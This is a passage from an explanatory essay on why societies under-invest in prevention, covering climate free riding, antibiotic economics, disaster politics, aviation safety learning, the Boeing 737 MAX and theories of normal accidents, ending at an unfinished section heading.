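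Some evidence suggests that countries respond to each other, at least in what they promise. *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges*, a University of Chicago working paper, estimates that other countries pledge between 2.5 and 10.8 tonnes of emissions cuts for each tonne the United States pledges. Pledging cuts is easier than making them, though, and countries may have made similar pledges for their own reasons.

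Recent American policy fits the domestic explanation better. The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. Each reversal followed a change of party in the White House, not a matching change in the costs and benefits to the country. Free riding probably explains why countries on average do too little, and domestic politics explains much of the difference between one government and the next.

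### Antibiotic resistance since 1945

Alexander Fleming ended his Nobel lecture on penicillin, in December 1945, with a warning about resistance. In his example, a man buys penicillin for a sore throat and takes too little. The surviving bacteria become resistant, and he passes them to his wife, who dies of pneumonia because the drug no longer works. At one London hospital, the bacteriologist Mary Barber found penicillin resistance in 14% of samples of *Staphylococcus*, a common cause of wound infections, in 1946 and in 59% in 1948.

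Suppose an infection contains a billion bacteria and one in 100 million has a mutation that protects it from a drug. The drug kills all but ten. If the immune system doesn't kill those ten and they double every half hour, there will be a billion resistant bacteria in about 13 hours. Bacteria can also pass resistance genes to bacteria of other species. Fleming worried most about people taking too little of an antibiotic. Because every use of an antibiotic favours resistant bacteria, doctors now worry at least as much about people taking antibiotics they don't need.

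For several decades chemists kept ahead of resistance by finding new drugs. British doctors began using methicillin against resistant *Staphylococcus* in 1959, and bacteria that resisted it (MRSA) appeared within two years, but other drugs were on the way. Nearly every class of antibiotic in use today was discovered before 1990.

The Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance (GRAM) project, an international research group, publishes the most widely cited estimates of deaths from antibiotic resistance. Its 2024 study in *The Lancet* estimates that 1.14 million people died in 2021 who would have lived if their infections had responded to the drugs. The estimate rises to 4.71 million when it includes everyone who died with a resistant infection and would have lived if they had not been infected at all. Many poor countries have few laboratories that test for resistance, so the researchers had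 to fill large gaps in the data with statistical models.

The smaller figure was 1.06 million in 1990, so deaths have grown much more slowly than the world's population. Since then, deaths from resistance have fallen by more than half among children under five, largely because fewer of them catch serious infections, but have risen by more than 80% among people aged 70 or over. GRAM projects that the smaller figure will reach 1.91 million in 2050, with a total of 39 million deaths from 2025 to 2050.

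Some countries have reduced parts of the antibiotic resistance problem. MRSA bloodstream infections in England fell by more than 80% in the decade after 2003, when hospitals had to report them and improve hygiene. British farmers have cut their use of antibiotics by more than half since 2014. In 2024 the UN's members set a goal of reducing deaths associated with resistance by 10% by 2030, but set no penalty for missing it.

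The number of antibacterial treatments in clinical trials fell from 97 in 2023 to 90 in 2025, according to the World Health Organization. It judged only 15 of the 90 innovative, and only five worked against any of the bacteria it considers most dangerous.

### Why a new antibiotic earns so little

Drug companies normally want as many patients as possible to use a new drug, but doctors try to reserve a new antibiotic for patients whom older drugs can't help, because each use gives bacteria another chance to become resistant. Those patients take it for a week or two, while someone with high blood pressure may take pills for thirty years. American hospitals also often receive a fixed payment for each patient's stay, so they have to pay for an expensive antibiotic from their own budget.

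Suppose 5,000 patients a year need a reserve antibiotic that sells for $4,000 a course. The company that makes it takes in $20 million a year. If making the drug, monitoring its safety and paying staff cost $40 million a year, the company loses money even before it recovers what it spent on research. Yet the drug may be worth far more than $20 million to everyone else. Having it available makes surgery and chemotherapy safer even for patients who never take it, but the company can't charge those patients.

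Achaogen, a small Californian company, spent about 15 years developing plazomicin, an antibiotic for infections that resist most other drugs. American regulators approved it in June 2018 for complicated urinary tract infections. It brought in less than $1 million that year, and in April 2019 Achaogen filed for bankruptcy. A few months later the World Health Organization added plazomicin to its list of essential medicines. The Indian company Cipla bought most of the rights to the drug for about $16 million.

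Besides its difficulties in the market, Achaogen had failed to win approval for plazomicin in bloodstream infections, where doctors needed it more. Regulators had found the trial too small to be convincing. But other antibiotic companies failed too. Melinta, which had four approved antibiotics, filed for bankruptcy in December 2019. Novartis and Sanofi, two of the world's largest drug companies, had both given up antibiotic research the year before.

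### How subscription payments have fared

A government can pay a company for access to an antibiotic instead of for each dose, much as a town pays its fire brigade whether or not there is a fire. The company then has no reason to push sales, and doctors can keep the drug in reserve without bankrupting its maker.

England began the best-known trial of fixed payments for antibiotics in July 2022. The National Health Service (NHS) agreed to pay up to £10 million a year each for two antibiotics, one from Shionogi and one from Pfizer, however much its doctors used. In 2024 the government turned the trial into a permanent scheme for the whole United Kingdom, with payments of £5 million to £20 million a year for each drug, depending on its value to the NHS.

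The scheme has shown that a health service can put a price on such a drug and that companies will accept the terms, but not yet that subscriptions produce new antibiotics. The first two drugs were already on the market, and a new one usually takes more than ten years to develop.

Britain is also too small to fund antibiotic research alone. A subscription of £10 million a year comes to £100 million over ten years, while developing a drug can cost a billion or more once failures are included. Britain accounts for roughly 3% of the world's spending on medicines. If every other country paid in proportion, a company would receive about £330 million a year, or £3.3 billion over ten years, which would probably be enough. But once a drug exists, a country that never paid a subscription can still buy it by the dose, so countries can free ride on antibiotics much as they do on emissions cuts.

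The United States matters most because it is the largest market for medicines. The PASTEUR Act, a bill first introduced in 2020, would have let the government offer contracts of $750 million to $3 billion for each important new antibiotic, but three successive Congresses ended without passing it. Sweden guarantees companies a minimum income for certain antibiotics, mainly to keep them available to its own hospitals, but the amounts are too small to pay for research.

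### Where the two efforts broke down

Climate change remains unsolved mainly because people don't make enough use of the techniques that already exist. Engineers know how to make electricity without burning fuel, but countries haven't found an agreement that makes deep emissions cuts worthwhile for each of them. Cheaper technology can partly replace that agreement. In Barrett's example, if a cut cost 2 instead of 4, a country would have a net gain of 1 from cutting even if nobody else did, so it would no longer need a treaty. Solar power is now cheap enough to be worthwhile without a treaty in many places, but low-emission steel, cement and long flights mostly are not.

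The first obstacle to solving antibiotic resistance is that too few governments will pay for drugs they hope to use rarely. Unlike solar panels, antibiotics gradually stop working as more people use them, so even a country that paid generously for a good drug today would have to pay for its replacement later.

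## Does public attention lead to effective action?

Climate change gets far more public attention than antibiotic resistance, and governments have solved neither problem. Attention isn't enough by itself, but it may be necessary. It often leads governments to act, though they tend to do more to help disaster victims than to prepare for future disasters.

### How attention rises and fades

The American economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages.

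1. Pre-problem: some experts are alarmed, but the public isn't. Conditions are usually worse now than when the public eventually notices.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm: a dramatic event, such as the American riots of 1965–67, frightens people, and politicians promise to solve the problem soon.
3. Realising the cost: people learn that a solution would be expensive and that many of them benefit from the cause. Drivers create smog, for example, but they like having cars.
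4. Declining interest: some people get discouraged, some avoid the subject because it worries them, and others are bored. By then a newer issue is usually at stage two.
5. Post-problem: interest returns only now and then, but agencies and programmes created during the excitement usually carry on.

Downs thought problems likely to go through the cycle generally have three features: most people don't suffer from them directly, a majority or a powerful minority benefits from whatever causes them, and they aren't exciting to watch, at least not for long.

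The fifth stage is fairly hopeful, and pollution is a good example. American concern about it peaked around 1970, when the government set up the EPA and Congress passed the Clean Air Act. Interest then fell, but the agency kept working, and over the next fifty years emissions of six common air pollutants fell by more than three quarters. Downs's own example held up less well. He pointed out that the Office of Economic Opportunity, an anti-poverty agency, still existed, but Congress replaced it in 1975 and closed its successor in 1981.

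Not every issue follows this pattern. Americans almost always worry about the economy, and campaigners can sometimes hold public attention on an issue for decades. But the US government has tended to create and reorganise agencies during or just after a peak of public concern, so reformers may have only a short time to set up something that lasts.

### When a disaster changes policy

Sudden disasters often start the second stage. In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Birkland compared the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. He found that disasters changed policy most when an organised group already had a proposal ready. Seismologists and engineers used earthquakes to argue for safer buildings. Few groups did the same after hurricanes, so Congress mostly discussed relief. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island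 nuclear plant, well-organised supporters and opponents of nuclear power argued, and Congress debated at length but settled little.

Public attention can lead to quick action when a proposal already exists. Congress had argued about an oil spill law since the mid-1970s. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Congress unanimously passed a law in August 1990 that gradually required tankers to have double hulls. Similarly, countries had already begun negotiating protections for the ozone layer when scientists discovered the ozone hole in 1985.

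California's levees are a similar case. In January 2005 experts called the flood risk in the Central Valley a "ticking time bomb". That August, Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, and in 2006 Californians approved $4.1 billion for flood control with 64% of the vote. Support reached 67% in Los Angeles County, which most of the spending would not protect.

Later research supports the idea that disasters matter only under some conditions. Inquirer Technology's *Strong media coverage of natural disasters encourages policy change* (2020) reports on a study of 15 extreme weather events in the United States between 2012 and 2017, which found that policy change depended on a combination of factors, notably the number of deaths and the amount of media coverage. Magontier (2020), in *Does Media Coverage Affect Governments' Preparation for Natural Disasters?*, found that American communities hit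 by severe storms carried out more protective projects when newspapers covered storms heavily, but no extra projects when coverage was low. He suggests that local governments may avoid such projects because property investors could take raised buildings or new shelters as a sign that the area is dangerous.

Living through a disaster doesn't reliably change what people want from government. *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action*, which draws on a survey of more than 600,000 Germans before and after the 2021 floods, found that direct exposure had a negligible effect on concern about climate change. An average can hide opposite reactions, however. *Flooding the vote* (2025) found that exposure made people who had not previously voted Green four to five percentage points more likely to do so, but made previous Green voters less likely to vote Green again.

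### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward presidents for preparing for disasters. They compared county votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with the federal disaster money each county had received in the previous three years. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. They also adjusted for lasting differences between counties and for national conditions in each election.

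When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Voters did not measurably reward preparedness spending. Relief won votes only when the government paid it directly to individuals, not when it went to work such as clearing debris for a whole town. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

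Healy and Malhotra also estimated what preparedness was worth. In their data, spending 1% more on it over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. In money, an extra $6.7 million prevented $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 for each dollar. The benefit continues in later cycles, but they discounted it by about a third per cycle for interest and wear:

7.37 ÷ 1.48 + 7.37 ÷ 1.48² + 7.37 ÷ 1.48³ + … = 7.37 ÷ 0.48 ≈ $15

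The $15 figure is an average, and the next dollar would probably prevent less damage if officials had already chosen the most urgent projects. The figure is also uncertain, though people often quote it without a range. The standard error of the 0.105 estimate is 0.042, which gives a 95% range of about $3 to $27, and even $3 would be a good return.

Studies elsewhere partly agree. *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (Morvan and Paty, 2024) found that French voters did not reward mayors for prevention plans. In Germany, Bechtel and Hainmueller estimated that the government's response to the 2002 Elbe flood won the ruling party 7 percentage points in affected areas. A quarter of that gain lasted until the 2005 election, and none of it until 2009. Voters can reward preparation too. *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy* (Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez) found that a programme to help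 households in Mexico City cope with water shortages won votes. People could see the benefit in their own homes, which may be why.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the conclusion that voters don't care about prevention. In its 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief, while 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Increasing prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending.

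Both findings can be right, because voters may like prevention but not notice it. Gilens and his colleagues told people what each governor had spent, whereas few real voters know who strengthened a levee. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes research that also traces opposition to a lack of information about the benefits. Politicians may make this worse. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that state legislators underestimate how much voters care about preparedness, so they have little reason to advertise it.

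Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Americans approved 82% of the statewide referendums on disaster prevention that legislatures put to them, compared with 75% of all referendums from legislatures. But only 11 were on prevention, so one more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73%. The votes are reasonable evidence that prevention isn't unpopular, but not that it is unusually popular.

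### Does money go where it saves the most lives?

If governments spent safety money purely to reduce risk, an extra dollar would save about as much life in one programme as in another. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) examines this using published American estimates for 587 measures, comparing their net cost per year of life saved. The figures below are the paper's medians.

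| Type of measure | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medical care | $19,000 |
| Preventing injuries | $48,000 |
| Controlling toxic substances | $2,800,000 |
| All measures | $42,000 |

At these prices, the money spent to save one year of life by controlling toxic substances could save about 147 years through medical care. Controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants, one of the expensive measures, cost $2.8 million a year and saved at most one life per decade, according to a summary published by the think tank NCPA.

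In 1996 Tengs and John Graham, of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, asked how many deaths better spending could prevent. They estimated how fully people were carrying out each of 185 measures. The United States was spending about $21.4 billion a year on them and preventing about 56,700 deaths. If it had spent the same money on the most cost-effective measures in the set, it could have prevented roughly 60,200 more.

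Critics of regulation often used this result to argue that environmental rules were killing people by wasting money. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman objected that most of the environmental measures in the data had never come into force. Cancelling those measures would have freed no money, so the 60,200 deaths can't be blamed mainly on environmental regulation. Much of the possible gain would have come from wider use of medical and safety measures.

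The estimates also count only deaths, so they leave out benefits such as protecting children's intelligence or keeping a river alive. Many of the costs were forecasts, and forecasts of regulatory costs are often too high. The money would also be hard to redirect, because a factory that saves money on filters won't spend it on flu vaccines. But by these estimates toxin control is more than a hundred times as expensive as medical care, and these objections probably can't account for the whole difference. The data are good evidence that spending doesn't closely match risk, but weaker evidence for any particular number of avoidable deaths.

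### How attention goes to the wrong danger

Public concern is part of the reason that an agency's priorities can differ from the risks. In 1987 the EPA had about 75 of its own managers and experts rank 31 environmental problems by risk. They concluded that the agency's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched the risks. Hazardous waste sites, for instance, worried the public much more than they worried the experts.

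In 1999 Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran offered an explanation, which they called an availability cascade. People judge a danger partly by how easily examples come to mind, and they hear more examples when others are talking about it. So each person who expresses alarm makes the danger seem more plausible to the next. Other people join in because doubting the danger in public would make them look callous. Campaigners and companies can start a cascade deliberately.

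Small differences between people can decide whether a cascade happens. In a hypothetical town of 100 people, one person complains about a chemical smell regardless of what others do. Another will complain once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to 99. Everyone ends up complaining. A second town is identical, except that the person who needed one example needs two. There, only the first resident complains. The smell is the same in both towns, so the amount of alarm is a poor guide to the danger.

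Kuran and Sunstein's main example was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to an old chemical dump. In 1978 frightened residents drew national attention, and in 1980 Congress created the Superfund programme to clean up toxic waste sites. Kuran and Sunstein argued that there was little firm evidence of harm to residents. The example is less clear than they suggested, since a later state study found somewhat more birth defects than expected among residents' children.

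One proposal is to shield experts more from sudden public demands. That would probably prevent some waste, but it would also make correct alarms easier to ignore. The British officials who reassured the public about BSE needed more outside pressure, if anything.

News coverage distorts priorities even when nobody exaggerates. The economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. They found that the United States was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with the Olympic Games, which competed for news time. They also estimated that a food shortage had to kill nearly 40,000 people for every person killed by a volcano to have the same chance of American television coverage.

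Attention to one danger can also take resources from another. After the attacks of September 2001, the American government focused on terrorism and gave less attention to natural hazards. Birkland and a co-author concluded that this shift weakened the response to Hurricane Katrina more than the division of power between federal and state governments did, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*.

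### Why successful prevention loses support

Successful prevention removes the evidence that it was needed, a problem often called the preparedness paradox. If a river floods a town on average once every 20 years, the town has about a 60% chance of going ten years without a flood (0.95¹⁰), even with no wall. So if the town builds a wall and stays dry for ten years, a taxpayer can't easily tell whether the wall was worth the money.

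After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began a larger programme of flood protection, due to finish in 1978. Officials postponed completion to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their main concern. The questions were different, which explains part of the drop, but probably not most of it.

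A government can cancel a successful programme even when its results are visible. In the late 1990s the US federal disaster agency, FEMA, gave communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the same day that an earthquake struck near Seattle. Observers credited the programme with limiting the damage.

Vaccination can decline as people forget the disease it prevents. By 2000 the United States had stopped the continuous spread of measles, and few young parents had ever seen the disease. The share of children starting school with the measles vaccine fell from about 95% in 2019–20 to 92.5% in 2024–25, and in 2025 the country had more than 2,000 cases, the most since 1992. Distrust of health officials, which grew during the COVID-19 pandemic, also contributed to the decline in vaccination.

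### Pandemic preparedness since COVID-19

Few disasters have attracted as much attention as COVID-19. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than normally would have. Experts also had proposals ready, so on Birkland's account the pandemic was a very good opportunity to change policy.

Funding for pandemic preparedness has been disappointing. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years on vaccines, tests and other defences against future pandemics, and Congress provided almost none of it. In 2022 the WHO and the World Bank estimated that poorer countries needed an extra $10.5 billion a year from abroad to prepare. A Pandemic Fund was set up by governments that year, but when it asked for another $2 billion in 2024, governments pledged about half of that.

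Some governments then reversed earlier progress. In 2025 the American health department cancelled a contract with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine and ended 22 other mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, and the organisation cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth.

Negotiators did better on international rules. WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, with no country voting against it and 11 abstaining. It covers prevention, research and the sharing of vaccines. But countries can't sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing samples of dangerous germs and the benefits from them. They set a target of May 2026 for the annex. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. So even on the original timetable, no country could have ratified it until more than six years after the pandemic began. Separate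 changes to existing health rules, which the United States rejected, took effect in September 2025 and created a higher level of alert.

Politicians seem to have lost interest faster than voters did. When Gilens and his colleagues repeated their survey questions in 2023, support for more spending on disaster prevention had fallen by only 6.6 points, and respondents still strongly preferred prevention to relief. Some of what governments built during the emergency did outlast it, much as Downs would have expected, including a national system for detecting viruses in American wastewater.

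### When attention was needed

Public attention mattered most when solving a problem meant forcing a powerful group to accept a cost. Tanker owners were unlikely to pay for double hulls while their competitors used single ones, and Congress didn't force them to until the *Exxon Valdez* spill made further delay embarrassing. Attention also mattered when taxpayers had to approve a large sum at once, as with California's levees.

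Public attention led to effective action by itself only when people could act cheaply on their own. Americans who heard that spray cans damaged the ozone layer could buy a roll-on deodorant instead. Pandemic preparedness is much harder because governments have to fund it every year, and their voters rarely see the result.

Once an institution has a budget and a clear job, good work can continue with little public attention. The EPA kept reducing air pollution after public interest had faded. Guinea worm, a painful parasite that people catch from drinking water, infected about 3.5 million people in 1986 and 15 in 2024. Because there is no vaccine or drug for it, health workers taught villagers to filter their water and kept infected people out of ponds. Most people in the countries that paid for this have never heard of the disease, but donors kept funding the campaign and could see from the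 yearly case counts that it was working.

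## How much do societies learn from accidents?

A disaster can put a problem on the public agenda and show engineers exactly what went wrong. Commercial aviation is the best example of engineers learning from accidents. Flying has kept getting safer for more than fifty years, including long periods when few people outside the industry were paying attention.

### Half a century of safer flights

In a 2024 paper, Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his former student Jan Reig Torra calculated a passenger's risk of dying each time he or she boarded a commercial flight anywhere in the world. MIT News' *Study* gives these results:

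| Period | One death for every |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

The risk of death per boarding fell by about 7% a year, which halves it every decade. The figures include deliberate attacks but not COVID-19 caught on board. Poorer countries have improved at about the same pace but remain far behind. In 2018–22 the countries with the worst records had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding as those with the best.

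Aviation safety improved in 2025 by one measure and worsened by others. Fatal accidents on scheduled flights fell from ten in 2024 to four, but deaths rose from 296 to 387, according to the UN's aviation agency, ICAO. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), which also counts cargo and charter flights, recorded a rise in fatal accidents from seven to eight. A single Air India crash in Ahmedabad in June 2025 killed 260 people, 19 of them on the ground.

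Averages over several years are more reliable than figures for a single year. IATA's figures show one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–25. In 2026, up to early December, the deadliest crash of a civilian aircraft killed 17 people. ICAO's death rate for 2025 is equivalent to about one death for every 13 million passengers, close to Barnett's average for 2018–22. Progress may have slowed, but one year's death rate can't show whether it has, because a single bad crash changes it too much.

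### How an accident leads to a fix

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's pilots.

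The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, soon required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system so that everyone would hear about the next near miss. Pilots who promptly report an unintended violation can usually avoid a penalty, and NASA removes their names before sharing the report.

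After an accident, an international rule known as Annex 13 requires an investigation whose purpose is to prevent another one, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. It is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator. The NTSB can only make recommendations, but the FAA can order every airline to change a part or a procedure.

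With fewer accidents to study, regulators and airlines looked for danger signs in ordinary flights. In 1997, a White House commission set a goal of cutting the American fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years (Matthews 2007, *A Stellar CAST*). A joint team from government and industry chose the most promising safety measures. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* credits the team with an 83% fall in the risk of death on American commercial flights from 1998 to 2008. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because flying was getting safer worldwide. A few crashes can also change the American rate a great deal.

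Airlines also pool flight data in a programme called ASIAS, which began with seven airlines in 2007 and now includes more than 220 operators. By 2016 it had data from operators that flew 99% of American airline flights, according to NHTSA (2016), the road safety agency. At Denver, for example, collision alarms kept sounding on planes approaching two parallel runways, so officials introduced a slightly angled approach to one of them. FAA inspectors can watch an airline more closely if it hasn't considered the risks found in the shared data.

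Regulators can have data on a danger and still fail to act on it. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people aboard. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the NTSB blames the FAA for not acting in time on records of repeated close encounters near Reagan National Airport. After an earlier near miss of less than 200 feet, a working group had recommended moving or removing the helicopter route. The FAA left the route in place until after the crash, when it closed part of it, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*.

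Many countries don't finish their accident investigations. Under Annex 13, they should produce a final report within a year if possible. *Half of International Air Accident Probes Lack Final Reports* (Ryan, 2026) reports that investigators had not completed 128 of 268 investigations into accidents from 2018 to 2023. A separate count found final reports for only 41% of fatal accidents between 2020 and 2024. IATA's later figures show 63% for 2019–23, but only 19% in Africa, which also has the highest accident rate. This doesn't prove that missing reports cause crashes, because a government short of money and inspectors will struggle both to finish reports and to prevent crashes. ICAO's audits found that one of national regulators' greatest weaknesses is resolving safety issues they already know about, which suggests that the trouble often comes after a problem has been found.

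### The Boeing 737 MAX

Even the best regulators missed a fatal flaw in the Boeing 737 MAX. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but the software used only one at a time, and MCAS could activate again after the pilots had counteracted it. On both flights a sensor gave false readings, and MCAS forced the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

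Boeing had a commercial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed any. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the FAA's agreement. The FAA had also delegated much of the checking of the design to Boeing's employees.

Investigators suspected MCAS soon after the first crash. The FAA reminded pilots how to override it, and in December 2018 its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency still let airlines fly the plane while Boeing rewrote the software. After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the MAX. The FAA acted later than most, and American airlines couldn't use the plane for about 20 months. MCAS now compares readings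 from both sensors and activates only once each time they show the nose too high. Pilots also train for it in a simulator.

Learning from accidents protects people least when a design is new, because it hasn't had any accidents yet. This partly excuses missing the flaw before October 2018, though engineers already knew the danger of relying on one sensor, but it doesn't excuse the failure to fix it between the two crashes. The eventual repair was also too narrow to prevent other failures. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced its bolts, and the NTSB blamed Boeing's poor training and oversight in the factory.

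### Do large failures teach more than small ones?

Space launches are useful for studying this because failures are hard to hide. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai used the record of orbital launches since 1957 to estimate how an organisation's past successes and failures affect its chance of failing again. They found that organisations learn more from failures than from successes and forget the lessons of success faster.

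Researchers usually measure forgetting by giving old experience less weight each year. In a hypothetical example, an organisation that each year keeps 90% of what it learned from a failure and 70% of what it learned from a success would have 59% of the first lesson (0.9⁵) and 17% of the second (0.7⁵) after five years. Madsen and Desai found that the organisations they studied did forget lessons from failure more slowly than lessons from success.

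The size of the failure mattered too. The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports that organisations that fail spectacularly often do better in the long run. Two NASA shuttle missions suggest why. In October 2002 a piece of foam fell from the fuel tank of the shuttle *Atlantis* and hit a booster. The mission succeeded and NASA kept flying. In January 2003 foam from the same part of the tank hit the wing of *Columbia*, which broke up on its return, killing seven astronauts. strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* reports that within months investigators had reviewed 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews.

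So people may learn more from large failures mainly because they study them harder. In experiments by the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, people judged a manager whose space mission had escaped disaster by luck almost as favourably as one whose mission had gone smoothly. Morgan's *Learning From Failed Attempts* reports that Madsen himself recommends learning from smaller and cheaper mistakes.

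The launch results may overstate how much organisations learn from failure. An organisation that fails badly enough may lose its funding and stop launching, so the ones that remain in the data are those that recovered. An organisation that was merely unlucky would also tend to do better next time without learning anything.

Dahlin and Baum (2007), in *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, studied the accident costs of the largest American freight railways from 1975 to 2001. Railways learned more from their own accidents when their accident rate was close to the level they aimed for, and more from other railways' accidents when it was well above or below that level. Apparently, a company that is doing about as well as it expects has little reason to look elsewhere for ideas.

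Dahlin and Baum's *My Accident or Yours?* distinguishes four ways a railway can learn from accidents. It can investigate its own, copy how other railways responded to theirs, adopt recommendations from outside investigators, or follow new rules that regulators base on patterns across many accidents. The paper stresses the importance of outside agencies for learning from other companies. United's and TWA's pilots are a good example of what happens without such an agency.

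### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents however hard people try to learn from earlier ones. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that people can't stop a failure from spreading.

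Small faults in such a system will occasionally combine into something that the operators don't understand until it is too late. Safety devices can make this worse by adding more parts that can interact. In Perrow's view, better management can't fully solve the problem either, because complexity requires people on the spot to improvise, while tight coupling requires them to follow central orders exactly. He claimed only that nobody could eliminate these accidents, not that they would be frequent. He recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

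A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to manage such systems safely, among them aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. They called these high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, officers normally give the orders, but even a junior sailor can stop a landing if the deck isn't safe. Crews also train constantly and look for small errors. In one well-known story, a sailor reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. His superiors diverted the aircraft in the air until the crew found the tool, and the next day they commended him.

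The two theories are hard to test against each other. If a system goes decades without a disaster, Perrow can say that one just hasn't happened yet, and if an admired organisation has a disaster, his critics can say it wasn't highly reliable after all. The Berkeley researchers also chose organisations with good records, so they couldn't tell whether organisations with bad records did many of the same things.

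Nuclear power is a reasonable test case. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 inspired much of Perrow's theory. A pump stopped, a relief valve stuck open, and a light on the control panel misled operators into thinking the valve had closed. They believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. This looks like the kind of confusing combination Perrow described, but operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in September 1977, when a similar valve stuck open. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to warn its other customers, but it had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

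Similar warnings existed before the other two major accidents. Soviet specialists knew by 1983 that lowering the control rods into a Chernobyl-type reactor could briefly speed up the reaction instead of slowing it, but the operators didn't get a proper warning. In April 1986, at the end of a badly managed test, they pressed the emergency shutdown button and the reactor exploded. In Japan, engineers at the company that ran the Fukushima plant calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. Managers asked for more research instead of building defences. In March 2011 a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded the plant's backup power supply, and three reactors melted down.

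In all three cases, somebody had identified the critical weakness beforehand, which counts against the idea that these particular accidents were inevitable. Perrow could fairly reply that warnings are easy to pick out afterwards and that large organisations will always lose some.

The American nuclear industry learned from Three Mile Island. Power companies set up an institute to inspect their plants and share reports of incidents, partly because they feared that another accident at any one plant could close them all. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. This decline is some of the best evidence for the Berkeley group's view, but the shutdown rate measures how smoothly plants run and would not reveal a danger such as a sea wall that is too low.

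There have been too few major nuclear accidents to show whether reactors have become safer. The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, with three major accidents. At that rate, the roughly 440 reactors in operation would have one about every 15 years. None has happened since 2011, but the chance of that would have been about one in three even if safety had not improved.

### Do people use up the safety they gain?

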